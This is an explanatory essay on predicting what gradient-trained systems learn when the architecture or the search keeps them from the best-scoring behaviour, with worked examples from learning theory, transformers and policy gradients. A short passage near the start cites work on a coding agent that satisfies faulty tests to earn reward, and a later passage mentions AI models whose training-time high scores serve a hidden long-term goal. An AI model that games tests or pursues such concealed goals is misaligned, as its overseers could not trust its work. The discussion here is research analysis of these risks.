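# Predicting what gradient-trained systems learn when some optimal solutions are out of reach

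## Objective, architecture and search: what each contributes to a trained system

Gradient-based training is the standard way to build modern machine-learning systems, such as image classifiers, game-playing programs and large language models. Engineers choose an objective, which is a numerical measure of success, and an architecture, which is the model's fixed structure (its inputs, memory, depth, width and connections). An algorithm then searches for good values of the model's many adjustable numbers, changing them little by little so that the measure improves. What the trained system does depends on the objective, the architecture and the search.

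To predict a system's behaviour before anyone has built or tested it, people often look only at the training objective and assume that training will produce whichever behaviour scores best on it. This is an objective-level argument. It is easy to make because it requires no knowledge of the network's internals, and it is often right. It fails when the architecture cannot represent the best-scoring behaviour or when the search does not find it.

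### Basic terms

A model's parameters, written together as θ, are the numbers that training adjusts. Each setting of θ makes the model compute one function from inputs to outputs. The objective J(θ) scores that setting, and higher is better. Many textbooks instead use a loss, which is the objective with its sign flipped, so lower is better.

In reinforcement learning, the model is an agent that receives observations from an environment and acts on it. Its policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action a in each situation s. The reward R(s, a) is a number that grades action a in situation s. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, states the agent's objective as the expected sum of rewards over an episode, J(θ) = E[R(s₀, a₀) + … + R(s_T, a_T)]. The optimal policy maximizes this expected sum.

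The gradient ∇J(θ) is a list with one entry per parameter, and each entry is the rate at which the score rises as that parameter increases. A gradient step moves each parameter slightly in the direction that raises the score: θ_new = θ_old + η∇J(θ_old), where η, the learning rate, is a small positive number. Training repeats this step many times. Each step uses only information about the score near the current parameters.

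A reinforcement learner usually has to estimate the gradient, because nobody can write down exactly how the environment will respond. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains REINFORCE, one of the earliest methods in the family called policy gradients. For each episode the agent plays, the algorithm adds up the gradients of the log-probabilities of the actions taken and weights the sum by the episode's total reward. The update makes actions more probable if they led to high returns and less probable if they led to low ones. An action that the agent never took adds no term to the sum, however good it would have been.

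A stationary point is a parameter setting where ∇J(θ) = 0, so a gradient step doesn't change the parameters. It may be a global optimum, the best setting overall, or a local optimum, where J(θ) ≥ J(θ′) for every nearby θ′ but some distant setting is better. It may also be a saddle, from which the score rises in some directions and falls in others, as x² − y² does at the origin.

*Optimization and Deep Learning*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives a one-parameter example in which the loss is x·cos(πx) for x between −1 and 2. The curve has a shallow dip near x = −0.3, where the loss is about −0.18, and a much deeper one near x = 1.1, where it is about −1.05, with a hump between them. Gradient descent in small steps from x = 0 slides into the shallow dip and stays there, while from x = 0.5 it reaches the deeper one. The two runs have the same objective and model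 and differ only in where they start. A different algorithm might also have changed the result. Most training computes each step from a small random batch of data, and the resulting noise can move the parameters out of a shallow dip.

### The argument in premises

Written out, the objective-level argument runs:

1. Each training step changes the parameters in a direction that raises the score on the objective.
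2. Behaviour B scores higher on the objective than any other behaviour.
3. Therefore training will produce a model that does B.

The essay *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes a case of this form. A coding agent earns reward for every test its program passes, plus a score from a second model that grades the work. Some of the tests are wrong. An agent that satisfies only the correct tests misses some reward, so the objective-level prediction is an agent that satisfies the faulty ones too.

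The conclusion does not follow from the two premises. Premise 1 is about small changes to the model's current parameters, while premise 2 ranks all behaviours, including ones that no setting of this model's parameters would produce. The conclusion follows only if we also assume that B is representable, meaning that some setting of the parameters produces it, and reachable, meaning that this training procedure can arrive at such a setting from this starting point.

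Training can only reach solutions that the architecture can represent, so the first assumption is logically redundant. It is still useful to separate the two because they fail for different reasons and need different fixes. If the architecture cannot represent B, the engineer has to change the model. If B is representable but training doesn't reach it, a new starting point, different data or another algorithm may be enough.

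The second assumption is also awkward, because anyone who could show directly that training arrives at B would not need the premise that B scores best. The objective-level argument is useful only where a high score is itself good evidence that training will arrive at B, and the strength of that evidence varies from case to case. The essay on behavioural selection acknowledges this. Its author thinks many current models probably finish reinforcement learning without certain reward-earning tricks because they never tried them during training. The author therefore treats a high score as an important but not decisive factor, to be weighed against whatever else makes some kinds of model more likely than others.

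### Four solutions and the distances between them

"The optimal solution" can mean any of four things. The best conceivable solution is the behaviour with the highest score, whether or not anything could produce it. The best representable solution is the highest-scoring behaviour that the architecture can produce. The best reachable solution is the highest-scoring one that the training procedure can reach from its starting point. The endpoint is the model that training has produced when time or money runs out. Each of these scores no higher than the one before it. In an objective-level argument, one infers the endpoint directly from the best conceivable solution, without considering the two in between.

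Learning theory has standard names for the losses along the way. Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, split the shortfall of a trained model into three terms:

E = E_app + E_est + E_opt

The approximation error E_app is the gap between the best possible function and the best one in the family the learner can choose from. The estimation error E_est arises because the learner is trained on only a finite sample of the population. The optimization error E_opt arises because the algorithm does not find the best fit to that sample. Estimation error strongly affects how a model performs on new data, but the objective-level argument is about the training score, so the other two errors matter more in judging it. In this setting, approximation error is the score lost because the architecture cannot represent the best solution, and optimization error is the score lost because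 training does not find the best solution the architecture can represent.

The following numerical example uses three decision rules from *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995). The quick rule takes 2 seconds and picks an action worth 0.2, the medium rule takes 5 seconds and picks one worth 0.5, and the slow rule takes 7 seconds and picks one worth 0.7. A program is a list of rules that a machine runs in order. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any time between 0 and 10 seconds. At the deadline, the machine takes the best action recommended by any rule it has completed. If it has completed none, it scores nothing.

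Suppose no action scores higher than the one the slow rule picks. The best conceivable behaviour is to take that action immediately, for a score of 0.70, but this machine needs 7 seconds to find it. The best program the machine can run applies the quick rule and then the medium one. The deadline has a probability of 0.5 of falling between 2 and 7 seconds, when only the quick rule has finished, and a probability of 0.3 of falling later, after both have finished, so the expected score is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25.

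A crude search can stand in for gradient steps, since a list of rules has no gradient. The search starts from an empty list. At each step it may add one rule to the end or delete one, and it keeps the first change that raises the score. It tries adding the quick rule first, then the slow, then the medium. The first step adds the quick rule, which gives a score of 0.16, and the second adds the slow rule, which raises the score to 0.21. The search then stops, because any further rule would finish after the last possible deadline and no deletion raises the score. Replacing the slow rule with the medium one would raise the score to 0.25, but that takes two changes, and the first lowers the score. If the search is limited to one step, it ends with the quick rule alone.

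| Solution | Program | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Best conceivable | The slow rule's action, taken immediately | 0.70 |
| Best representable | Quick rule, then medium | 0.25 |
| Best reachable | Quick rule, then slow | 0.21 |
| Endpoint after one step | Quick rule alone | 0.16 |

The approximation error is 0.70 − 0.25 = 0.45, and the optimization error is 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09. More training would recover 0.05 of the optimization error. This search will never recover the other 0.04, however long it runs, because it converges to a local optimum.

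Bottou and Bousquet studied loss of the first sort. Their analysis of gradient algorithms assumed a convex loss, one with a single minimum, so an algorithm with enough time can get arbitrarily close to the best fit. They still found good reasons to stop early, because a rough fit to many examples can beat an exact fit to few when computing time is the scarce resource. An engineer may therefore stop short of the optimum on purpose. An algorithm can also stop short by accident, on a nearly flat stretch of the curve. Dive into Deep Learning gives the example of minimising tanh(x) from x = 4, where the slope is about 0.0013 and progress is extremely slow.

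Neural networks generally have non-convex losses, so training can fall permanently short of the global optimum. Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* that convergence to a stationary point does not by itself limit how far the result is from that optimum. A guarantee needs assumptions about the architecture, the starting parameters, the loss and the data. One sufficient condition, together with a suitable step size, is the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality, ‖∇L(θ)‖² ≥ 2c(L(θ) − L*), where L is the training loss, L* its lowest possible value and c a positive constant. Where the inequality holds, a zero gradient implies that the loss equals L*, so every stationary point is a global optimum. Theorists have proved that it holds along the path of training for sufficiently wide networks with suitable scaling and initialisation, so the assumption that training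 can reach the optimum is sometimes justified by a theorem. In other cases it is often made for convenience. Two of the three kinds of analysis that Jiao and colleagues review set the optimization error to zero and study the best-fitting network without specifying how to compute it.

In the mail-sorting example, the medium rule alone also scores 0.25, the same as the quick rule followed by the medium one. Yet the two programs behave differently, because only one has an action ready if the deadline falls after 3 seconds. Premise 2 refers to a single behaviour that beats all others, and there may be no such behaviour. Even where the best training behaviour is unique, different internal causes can produce it. *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up to the essay on behavioural selection, lists several candidates for an AI system, including a desire for reward, a long-term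 goal that makes high scores useful for now, and a patchwork of narrower drives. All of them could produce the same top-scoring behaviour in training and quite different behaviour afterwards. Some researchers deny that trained agents come to pursue reward at all.

### Bounded optimality

Russell and Subramanian wanted a standard of good performance that a real machine could meet. The classical standard, perfect rationality, picks the best agent function, where an agent function is any mapping from the history of what the agent has perceived to its next action:

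f_opt = argmax_f V(f, **E**)

V is the expected value of the results in a set of environments **E**, and "argmax" means the choice that makes V largest. The maximisation is over all functions, including those that no machine can carry out in time. In tournament chess, for example, a program on a desktop computer could in principle choose the best move by searching every line of play to the end of the game. But it would lose on time, so the computer cannot implement the perfectly rational function for tournament chess.

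Bounded optimality moves the maximisation from functions to programs. Given a machine M and the set 𝓛_M of all programs that M can run, the bounded-optimal program is

l_opt = argmax over l in 𝓛_M of V(l, M, **E**)

A computer with 8 megabytes of memory has a finite set of possible programs, so at least one of them has the best expected tournament result. For a neural network, the architecture corresponds to M and a parameter setting to the program l. The bounded-optimal program is then the best solution the architecture can represent, and approximation error no longer counts in the comparison because the standard already includes the machine's limits. Restating premise 2 as "B is the best thing this architecture can do" therefore repairs the first hidden assumption.

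The definition of bounded optimality picks out a program by its score but doesn't specify how to find it. Russell and Subramanian treat learning in a separate theorem. They assume a learner that, for each running time, comes within ε of the best available rule with high probability, and that estimates the value of each rule to within ε_q. They then prove that the program assembled from the learned rules falls short of the bounded-optimal one by at most ε + 2ε_q, again with high probability. The proof relies on the assumption that the learner's search is near-optimal. A gradient-trained network has such a guarantee only under conditions like those that Jiao and colleagues describe. Without it, training may never find the best program for the machine.

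With an obstacle of either kind, we can't conclude that training will produce a behaviour just because it scores best. The objective might still help us predict what the system learns, for example by ranking the behaviours that remain available or ruling some of them out. So for each obstacle, we need to ask which parts of an objective-level argument still hold.

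## When the architecture cannot represent the best solution

If we know exactly how an architecture restricts a model, we can often calculate the best solution the model can represent and predict that training will produce it.

### The absent-minded driver

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) studies decision-makers who forget, using the example of a driver heading home on a highway with two exits. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, and the second leads home, worth 4. A driver who passes both spends the night in a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and the driver can't remember whether one has already gone by.

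A driver with a memory would continue at the first exit, leave at the second and score 4. The absent-minded driver has to use the same rule at both. Always exiting scores 0 and always continuing scores 1. Tossing a fair coin at each exit scores 1.25, because the driver sometimes passes the first exit and takes the second. If the driver continues with probability p, the expected score is

J(p) = (1 − p)·0 + p(1 − p)·4 + p²·1 = 4p − 3p²

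The slope, 4 − 6p, is zero at p = 2/3, where the score is 4/3. This is a very small example of bounded optimality. The approximation error is 4 − 4/3 = 8/3.

Gradient ascent easily finds this optimum. The curve is concave (its slope falls steadily as p rises), so it has a single peak. With a learning rate of 0.1, the update is p_new = p + 0.1(4 − 6p), and each step removes 60% of the remaining distance to 2/3. Starting from 0, p goes to 0.4, 0.56, 0.624 and 0.650. A neural network would usually compute p from an unbounded parameter θ, as p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The slope with respect to θ is p(1 − p)(4 − 6p), which has the same sign as the slope with respect to p, so ascent still moves towards 2/3, though slowly if p starts close to 0 or 1.

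At p = 2/3, the best the driver can do under the memory limit, the driver takes the wrong exit on 1/3 of trips, gets home on 2/9 and reaches the motel on 4/9. The best driver with full memory always gets home, so we would predict the wrong behaviour if we ignored the limit. The limited driver also acts at random, which is never necessary with full memory. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that randomising can beat every fixed plan only if the decision-maker may face the same choice more than once on one path without being able to tell the occasions apart. A single coin toss at the bar would not help, because it would only choose between a plan worth 0 and a plan worth 1. We can therefore use the architecture to predict when a trained system will act at random, as well as how well it will score.

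Piccione and Rubinstein also found that the driver's best plan can change on reaching an exit, which they called a paradox. Suppose the driver plans to continue with probability 2/3 and then reaches an exit. It is the first exit with probability 0.6, because the driver reaches the first exit on every trip and the second on only two trips in three. If the driver now recalculates the best p with that belief, the answer is 1/3. Aumann, Hart and Perry replied in *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997) that the considerations at the planning stage differ from those on the road, but are not inconsistent with them. Policy gradient training ends at the planner's answer of 2/3, because it scores whole trips and adjusts the one probability used at both exits, and so climbs 4p − 3p².

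This case is easy because it has only one peak. Restricting a policy can also produce several peaks, even in a problem with only two states, and then we need to know where training starts to predict what the system learns.

### A transformer that cannot update step by step

In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) did a similar calculation for a small transformer, the type of network behind large language models. They trained it to predict the next token, or symbol, in a sequence from a hidden Markov process, which moves at random between unseen states and emits one visible token at each step.

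Their process, Mess3, has three hidden states, A, B and C, and three tokens, a, b and c. At each step the process moves to each of the other two states with probability x, or stays put with probability 1 − 2x. The resulting state then emits the matching token with probability α and each of the other two tokens with probability (1 − α)/2.

The best predictor keeps track of a belief, the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far. It starts from π = (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). When token z arrives, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

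belief_new = belief·T⁽ᶻ⁾ / (belief·T⁽ᶻ⁾·**1**)

The matrix T⁽ᶻ⁾ holds the probabilities of moving from one state to another and emitting z. The vector **1** is a column of ones, so dividing by the denominator makes the result sum to 1. Each update depends on the previous belief, so the updates have to be calculated in sequence order.

A transformer processes all positions in parallel. At position d, its attention mechanism adds the sum of A_{d,s}·v_s over all positions s up to d, where the attention weights A_{d,s} are never negative and sum to 1. In a one-layer model, the vector v_s depends only on the token at s and its position. Such a layer can add up separate contributions from earlier tokens, but it cannot use the belief from one step to compute the next.

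Piotrowski and colleagues asked what Bayesian updating becomes under that limit. Suppose an observer sees only one token, z. The belief just after it is b_z = π·T⁽ᶻ⁾/(π·T⁽ᶻ⁾·**1**), which for token a is (α, (1 − α)/2, (1 − α)/2). If n more steps pass and the observer sees nothing else, the belief becomes b_z·Tⁿ, where T is the matrix of transition probabilities between hidden states. The token's separate correction to the starting belief is therefore b_z·Tⁿ − π. Adding the corrections from every token so far gives the constrained belief:

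r_d = π + Σₙ (b_{z(d−n)}·Tⁿ − π), for n from 0 to d − 1

Here z(d − n) is the token n places back. For Mess3 this simplifies. T has 1 − 2x on the diagonal and x everywhere else, so it multiplies any vector whose entries sum to zero by 1 − 3x. The entries of b_z − π do sum to zero, and T leaves π unchanged. Hence

r_d = π + Σₙ (1 − 3x)ⁿ·(b_{z(d−n)} − π)

Attention to a token n places back should fall off as (1 − 3x)ⁿ, regardless of which tokens the sequence contains. At x = 0.15 the factor is 0.55, so the relative contributions for n = 0 to 4 are 1, 0.55, 0.30, 0.17 and 0.09.

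The constrained belief differs from the Bayesian one most when the same evidence keeps repeating. With x = 0.15 and α = 0.6, a run of a's gives these probabilities for state A:

| Tokens so far | Bayesian belief in A | Constrained belief in A |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| a, a | 0.735 | 0.747 |
| a, a, a | 0.788 | 0.827 |
| a very long run | 0.818 | 0.926 |

Bayesian updating gives less weight to an a that the observer already expected. The sum gives every a at a given distance the same weight, however predictable it was, so it overshoots.

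To test the calculation, Piotrowski and colleagues trained separate one-layer transformers for a range of values of α and x, each on about 15 million tokens. They recorded each network's internal activations for every possible input of up to ten tokens. In the model with x = 0.15 and α = 0.6, attention fell off at close to the predicted rate and hardly depended on which tokens were present. The vectors v_s formed three clusters, one for each token, at the corners of a triangle. When plotted, the activations just after the attention layer formed a fractal, and the constrained beliefs for the same inputs formed nearly the same one.

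The transformer also has a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which transforms the activations at each position separately. Without using earlier tokens directly, the MLP can nonlinearly adjust the sum that attention has already computed, for example by reducing an overshooting 0.926 towards 0.818. After the MLP, the pattern closely matched the full Bayesian beliefs. The objective alone would therefore have given a good prediction of the networks' outputs, but the researchers also needed the architecture to predict how the networks compute them.

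Their most telling test compared networks with one and two attention heads, the units described above. If x is greater than 1/3, then 1 − 3x is negative and the corrections alternate in sign. At x = 0.5 they run 1, −0.5, 0.25, −0.125. Attention weights can't be negative, so one head can't produce this sequence. Two heads can, if their vectors point in opposite directions and each attends to alternate positions. In this range, networks with one head learned an incomplete representation of the beliefs and predicted worse, while networks with two heads learned the alternating pattern and came close to the optimum.

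The fit is good for α between 0.2 and 0.6 and gets gradually worse outside that range. For the first two positions, the vectors that represent the input tokens had the opposite sign from the predicted one, and the researchers don't know why. They also have no formula for what the MLP does. More importantly for the objective-level argument, they assumed that the attention layer would learn the constrained update and checked the consequences, without deriving from the training procedure that gradient descent would arrive there.

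### When the best permitted weights are hard to identify

We could solve directly for the driver's best permitted policy. *Optimality and NP-Hardness of Transformers in Learning Markovian Dynamical Functions* (Ding, Lu and colleagues, 2025) studies a simplified transformer for which this step is hard.

In their task, each prompt contains n example sequences of 0s and 1s from one Markov chain, in which the probability of the next digit depends only on the current one. The prompt ends with a sequence missing its last digit, which the model has to predict. The transition probabilities change from prompt to prompt, so the model must work them out from the examples. The model has one layer of linear attention, which leaves out the step that makes attention weights positive and sum to 1.

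For sequences of length two, write each example as a pair (x, y). The model's prediction for a new x is

ŷ = (X₁·G_xx + X₂·G_xy + X₃·G_yy)·x

where G_xx, G_xy and G_yy are the averages of x², xy and y² over the examples. The coefficients come from four weights: X₁ = b₁A₁, X₂ = b₁A₂ + b₂A₁ and X₃ = b₂A₂. Because the weights multiply one another, the squared error is not a convex function of them. Ding and colleagues therefore relaxed the problem by treating each X as a free variable. The error is a strictly convex function of the X's, with a single minimum that they could write down exactly.

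Some values of X don't correspond to any real weights. For X = (1, 0, 1), b₁A₁ and b₂A₂ both equal 1, so the product of b₁A₂ and b₂A₁ must also be 1. But these two terms have to sum to 0, so their product can't be positive. No real weights give this X, and if the relaxed minimum were at such a point, the network could not reach it.

For sequences of length two, Ding and colleagues give explicit weights that attain the relaxed minimum. The layer has much less freedom on longer sequences. At length six, it has only 36 relevant weights, while the relaxed problem has 105 variables. Ding and colleagues also give an example of a longer chain whose relaxed optimum cannot be produced by any setting of the weights.

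They also prove that recovering weights that match a given relaxed optimum is NP-hard as the sequences get longer, so a method that was efficient in every case would also solve a large class of problems for which nobody has found an efficient algorithm. To prove this, they rewrite the matching equations as a bilinear program, whose constraints contain products of unknowns. They then use programs of that kind to encode the known hard problem of deciding whether two planes can separate two sets of points so that one set occupies exactly three of the four resulting regions.

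The theorem is about matching the relaxed optimum exactly. It doesn't establish that gradient descent will find poor weights, because training only has to lower the error and need not solve the matching problem. NP-hardness also concerns the worst case, and particular instances may be easy. But the relaxation does bound performance. Every real setting of the weights corresponds to some X, so no one-layer model can have a lower expected error than the relaxed minimum. We can therefore predict this bound even when we can't predict which behaviour training will produce.

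Ding and colleagues also trained models with one, two and three layers on prompts with ten examples of length six. For chains with three possible states, mean accuracy over five runs rose from 0.55 with one layer to 0.98 with three. A lower approximation error would explain the improvement. But extra layers change how training proceeds as well as what the network can represent, so the experiment can't rule out an additional effect on the search.

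### The best reward for a limited agent

The restriction may also lie in how far ahead an agent can plan. In 2010 Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, asked which reward a designer should give to such an agent. The designer has a fixed measure of success, R_O. The agent chooses its actions using a reward function R(·; θ), which the designer can adjust. The best reward parameters are

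θ* = argmax_θ E[long-run average of R_O when the agent plans with R(·; θ)]

The designer can set R equal to R_O if the agent has no limits, but a different R may lead to a higher R_O if the agent is limited.

Sorg and colleagues' main test used a three-by-three grid with three dead-end corridors. A simulated bird earns the designer 1 point for each worm it eats, and a new worm then appears at the end of a different corridor. The worm is never more than six steps away, so an agent that plans six steps ahead can always take it into account. Such an agent gained nothing from a modified reward. Agents that planned fewer steps ahead did significantly better with a reward adapted by an algorithm than with the designer's own.

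An agent that plans three steps ahead can't foresee reaching a worm five steps away. Every plan it considers scores zero under the designer's reward, so it moves at random. One of the modified rewards included a bonus for visiting places the agent had not been to recently. This bonus gives the agent a reason to leave an empty corridor, although the designer doesn't care about visits themselves.

With a flexible enough reward, the designer can compensate for any planning horizon. Suppose we want the agent to give action a in situation o the score C(o, a). We can set

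R(o, a) = C(o, a) − γ·Σ_{o′} T(o′ | o, a)·max_{a′} C(o′, a′)

where T is the agent's model of what happens next and γ is the weight it gives to each later step. An agent that plans indefinitely far ahead with this reward will arrive at exactly the scores C, because the subtracted term cancels what planning adds. The same holds if T is wrong. Sorg and colleagues tested this by giving agents a false map with no walls between the corridors. Agents of every planning depth eventually reached the best possible result, but learning took more than ten times as long.

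A reward table with a separate entry for every situation and action let agents at all planning depths approach the optimum. With the compact reward that included the bonus for unvisited places, agents that planned three to five steps ahead learned faster, but those that planned fewer than three settled below the optimum.

In these results, the designer's objective predicted the outcome well but was a poor guide to the agents' own rewards. Adapting the reward brought agents with very different limits to about the same number of worms. But for agents with short horizons, the best reward for collecting worms was not one that counted only worms.

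### Predicting orbits without Newtonian mechanics

An argument from the training objective can be wrong about a model's internal workings even when the model does very well on that objective. Suppose we train a network to predict the positions of planets, using data generated by Newton's laws. A model that used those laws would predict extremely well, but training may instead produce a model that predicts well without having learned Newtonian mechanics.

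Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested this conclusion in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on the resulting 20 billion tokens. Its predictions of the planets' positions in new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means they account for all the variation.

Vafa and colleagues devised an inductive bias probe to find out what the model had learned. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to extrapolate from limited data in one way rather than another. A model that has learned Newtonian mechanics should tend to extrapolate in terms of masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The researchers made 100 datasets of 100 examples each, in which the correct output was a simple function of these quantities. They trained a separate copy of the model further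 on each dataset, then compared its predictions for other inputs with those of an oracle, a simple learner that received the true quantities directly. The transformer often gave similar answers for orbits in very different physical states and different answers for orbits in very similar states.

They also trained the model to predict gravitational force. For our own solar system, they supplied the true force at 1% of the points, and the model predicted the rest poorly. They then trained it on the size of the force in thousands of simulated systems and used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to describe its predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. On five different samples of solar systems, the search returned five different wrong formulas, three of which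 did not involve distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law on every sample when applied to the oracle.

The same probe gave mixed results on the board game Othello. The researchers measured how far a model treats different move sequences alike when they lead to the same board, and how far it treats different boards differently. On both scales, 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A transformer trained on 20 million games scored 0.703 and 0.624, while one without that training scored 0.708 and 0.843. Yet about 90% of the top predictions from models trained on the game were legal moves. When trained models had to reconstruct the board, they often got it wrong but produced one with the same legal next moves as the real board. This fits the objective quite well, since two boards with the same legal next moves call for much the same prediction.

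The architecture also mattered. In a simpler task, where an agent moves along a line of five positions, a transformer scored 0.483 for treating equivalent histories alike. An LSTM, which reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a summary forward, scored 0.782. This may be because a transformer can look back at the entire history at every step, so it has less need to keep a compact record of the current state.

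*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure to particular design choices, so the failure doesn't show that a transformer is incapable of representing Newtonian mechanics. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own randomly initialized vector, so the network had to learn which positions were close together. Liu and colleagues found that the best linear readout of position from the trained vectors had an R² of only about 0.86. A circular orbit came out as a blurred cloud, which makes it hard to compute a distance, let alone a force.

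The vectors were free parameters, so they could have formed an orderly map, but training had not fully produced one. In smaller experiments on simple waves, Liu and colleagues found that the map improved with more data and worsened with more bins. Their fitted formula implies that doubling the number of bins requires a little over twice as much data for a map of the same quality.

They then removed the bins and gave the network the coordinates directly, adding random noise during training to make it more robust. It still did not learn Newton's force law when it could see 100 past positions. A linear readout recovered the dimensions and orientation of the planet's elliptical orbit with an R² of about 0.998, compared with about 0.9 for the force. The network appeared to be fitting an ellipse to the past positions and continuing it, similar to how Johannes Kepler described orbits before Newton's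 force law.

Liu and colleagues next restricted the network to the two most recent positions. Over a short interval Δt, Newtonian mechanics gives approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(r(t))·Δt²

where r is now the planet's position and a is its acceleration due to gravity. Two positions are therefore enough, provided the network works out the acceleration. With this restriction, the readout of force reached an R² of about 0.999, while the readout of the ellipse fell to about 0.9.

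This kind of readout shows only that the activations contain a quantity, and the network may not use it. The set-up was also simpler than that of Vafa and colleagues, with one planet per system and a single time interval. Even so, the experiment shows where the earlier argument went wrong. The networks with longer histories predicted more accurately, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise than a force computed from two. The objective therefore favoured Kepler's method over Newton's for a network that could see 100 positions.

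## How restricting a policy creates local optima

Restricting a policy can keep training from reaching the best behaviour even when the policy can still represent it. This can happen when the score has several peaks, unlike the score in the absent-minded driver problem, which has only one.

### Two states and one probability

*Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods* (Bhandari and Russo, 2019) gives an example with two states, left and right. At each step the agent chooses which state to be in next. Staying left costs 1, staying right costs nothing, and switching in either direction costs 2. The policy goes right with probability θ in both states, as it would have to if the agent couldn't tell them apart. The objective is to minimise the total discounted cost, where a cost t steps ahead is weighted by γᵗ.

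*Revisiting Policy Gradients for Restricted Policy Classes* (DeWeese and Qu, 2026) uses the same example with γ = 0.8 and an agent that starts on the left with probability 0.6 and on the right with probability 0.4. The agent's expected cost at the first step is (1 − θ)·1 + θ·2 = 1 + θ if it starts on the left and (1 − θ)·2 = 2 − 2θ if it starts on the right. The average, weighted by the starting probabilities, is 1.4 − 0.2θ.

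At every later step the agent is on the right with probability θ, because its previous move took it there with that probability. The expected cost of each later step is therefore (1 − θ)(1 + θ) + θ(2 − 2θ) = 1 + 2θ − 3θ². The later steps have a total weight of 0.8 + 0.8² + … = 4, so the whole cost is

J(θ) = 1.4 − 0.2θ + 4(1 + 2θ − 3θ²) = 5.4 + 7.8θ − 12θ²

The slope of the cost, 7.8 − 24θ, is positive below θ = 0.325 and negative above it, so the cost peaks there at 6.67. Gradient descent from any start below 0.325 reduces θ to 0, where the agent always goes left at a cost of 5.4. From any start above 0.325, it raises θ to 1, where the agent always goes right at a cost of 1.2. The slope is still positive at θ = 0, but θ is a probability and can't go any lower. Always going left is therefore a stationary point, which for parameters with limits like this means a setting from which no permitted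 small change gives a first-order improvement.

Always going right is the best policy with or without the restriction, so the approximation error is zero. If an agent ends up always going left, the 4.2 it loses is all optimization error, and more training would not help. The shape of the objective curve implies that training will end at one of two deterministic policies, and the starting point determines which. An agent with no initial preference has θ = 0.5 and reaches the best policy, while one that earlier training has taught to go left four times in five has θ = 0.2 and ends up always going left.

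### The missing intermediate policy

Now suppose the agent can see its state, so it has separate probabilities of going right, θ_L on the left and θ_R on the right. Both start at 0. Under this policy, the weighted sum of future costs is 5 from the left (1 per step, with weights that add up to 5) and 2 + 0.8 × 5 = 6 from the right.

If the agent goes right once and then always goes left, its cost starting from the left is 2 + 0.8 × 6 = 6.8, which is 1.8 more than if it stays. Its cost starting from the right is 0.8 × 6 = 4.8, which is 1.2 less than if it leaves. Gradient descent therefore keeps θ_L at 0 and raises θ_R, so the agent first learns to stay on the right when it starts there.

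As θ_R rises, the future cost from the right state, 6(1 − θ_R)/(1 − 0.8θ_R), falls. It drops below 3.75 once θ_R passes 0.75. Switching from the left then costs less than 2 + 0.8 × 3.75 = 5, which is less than staying costs, so θ_L starts to rise too. The total cost is 5.4 for always going left, 3.0 for staying in whichever state the agent starts in, and 1.2 for always going right.

An agent that can't see its state can't stay put in both states, because it can only raise θ in both at once. Near θ = 0 it makes 4.6 discounted visits to the left state for every 0.4 to the right, so the slope is 4.6 × 1.8 − 0.4 × 1.2 = 7.8, and the loss on the left outweighs the gain on the right. The best policy is still available to the restricted agent, but the route to it is gone.

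*The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* (Müller and Montúfar, 2021) shows that this contrast is general. If the agent sees its state, a continuous path leads from any policy to an optimal one without the reward ever falling. The paper also shows that, as a function of what the policy does on one observation, the expected reward is a ratio of two polynomials whose degree is at most the number of states that could have produced the observation. When only one state could have produced it, both polynomials are linear, and their ratio has no hump along any straight line. The formula for the cost from the right is an example. When two states share an observation, the degree can be two, which is enough to produce the hump in 5.4 + 7.8θ − 12θ².

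Müller and Montúfar prove that when an agent observes nothing and has two actions, a typical problem with n states has at most n + 2 critical points, including the two deterministic policies. The two-state example has three, at 0, 0.325 and 1.

The number of local optima can grow much faster when a restriction affects many parameters. *Aggressive Local Search for Constrained Optimal Control Problems with Many Local Minima* (2019) uses a family of control problems in which each of n control inputs may respond to only one measurement. The permitted controllers that keep the system stable fall into at least F_n disconnected sets, where F_n is a Fibonacci number, so there are at least 10,946 sets when n = 20. Every path from one set to another passes through unstable controllers, so a search that takes small steps and keeps the system stable ends in the set where it began.

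### Conditions that rule out bad stationary points

Many restrictions do not create local optima. Bhandari and Russo explain why using policy improvement, a standard step in solving decision problems. In each state, the improved policy takes the action that is best if the agent follows its current policy afterwards. A class of policies is closed under policy improvement if improving any member gives another member.

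They prove that, assuming some smoothness, every stationary point is a global optimum if the class is closed in this sense and two other conditions hold. First, the problem of choosing the best next move from within the class, with the current policy taking over afterwards, must have no suboptimal stationary points. Second, the starting distribution must cover every part of the state space that an optimal policy visits.

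The proof uses the fact that the policy gradient equals the gradient of the one-step problem at the current policy. If training has reached a stationary point, the current policy is also stationary in the one-step problem, so no policy in the class makes a better next move. Because the class is closed, no policy outside it does either. The starting distribution ensures that this holds in all the states that matter, so the current policy is optimal.

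In the two-state example, the one-step problem is linear in θ and the agent may start in either state, so the only condition that fails is closure under policy improvement. For every policy with θ below 0.75, including always going left, the improved policy is to stay put, which no value of θ produces. Training still succeeds when θ starts between 0.325 and 0.75, so it doesn't always get stuck when the policy class isn't closed.

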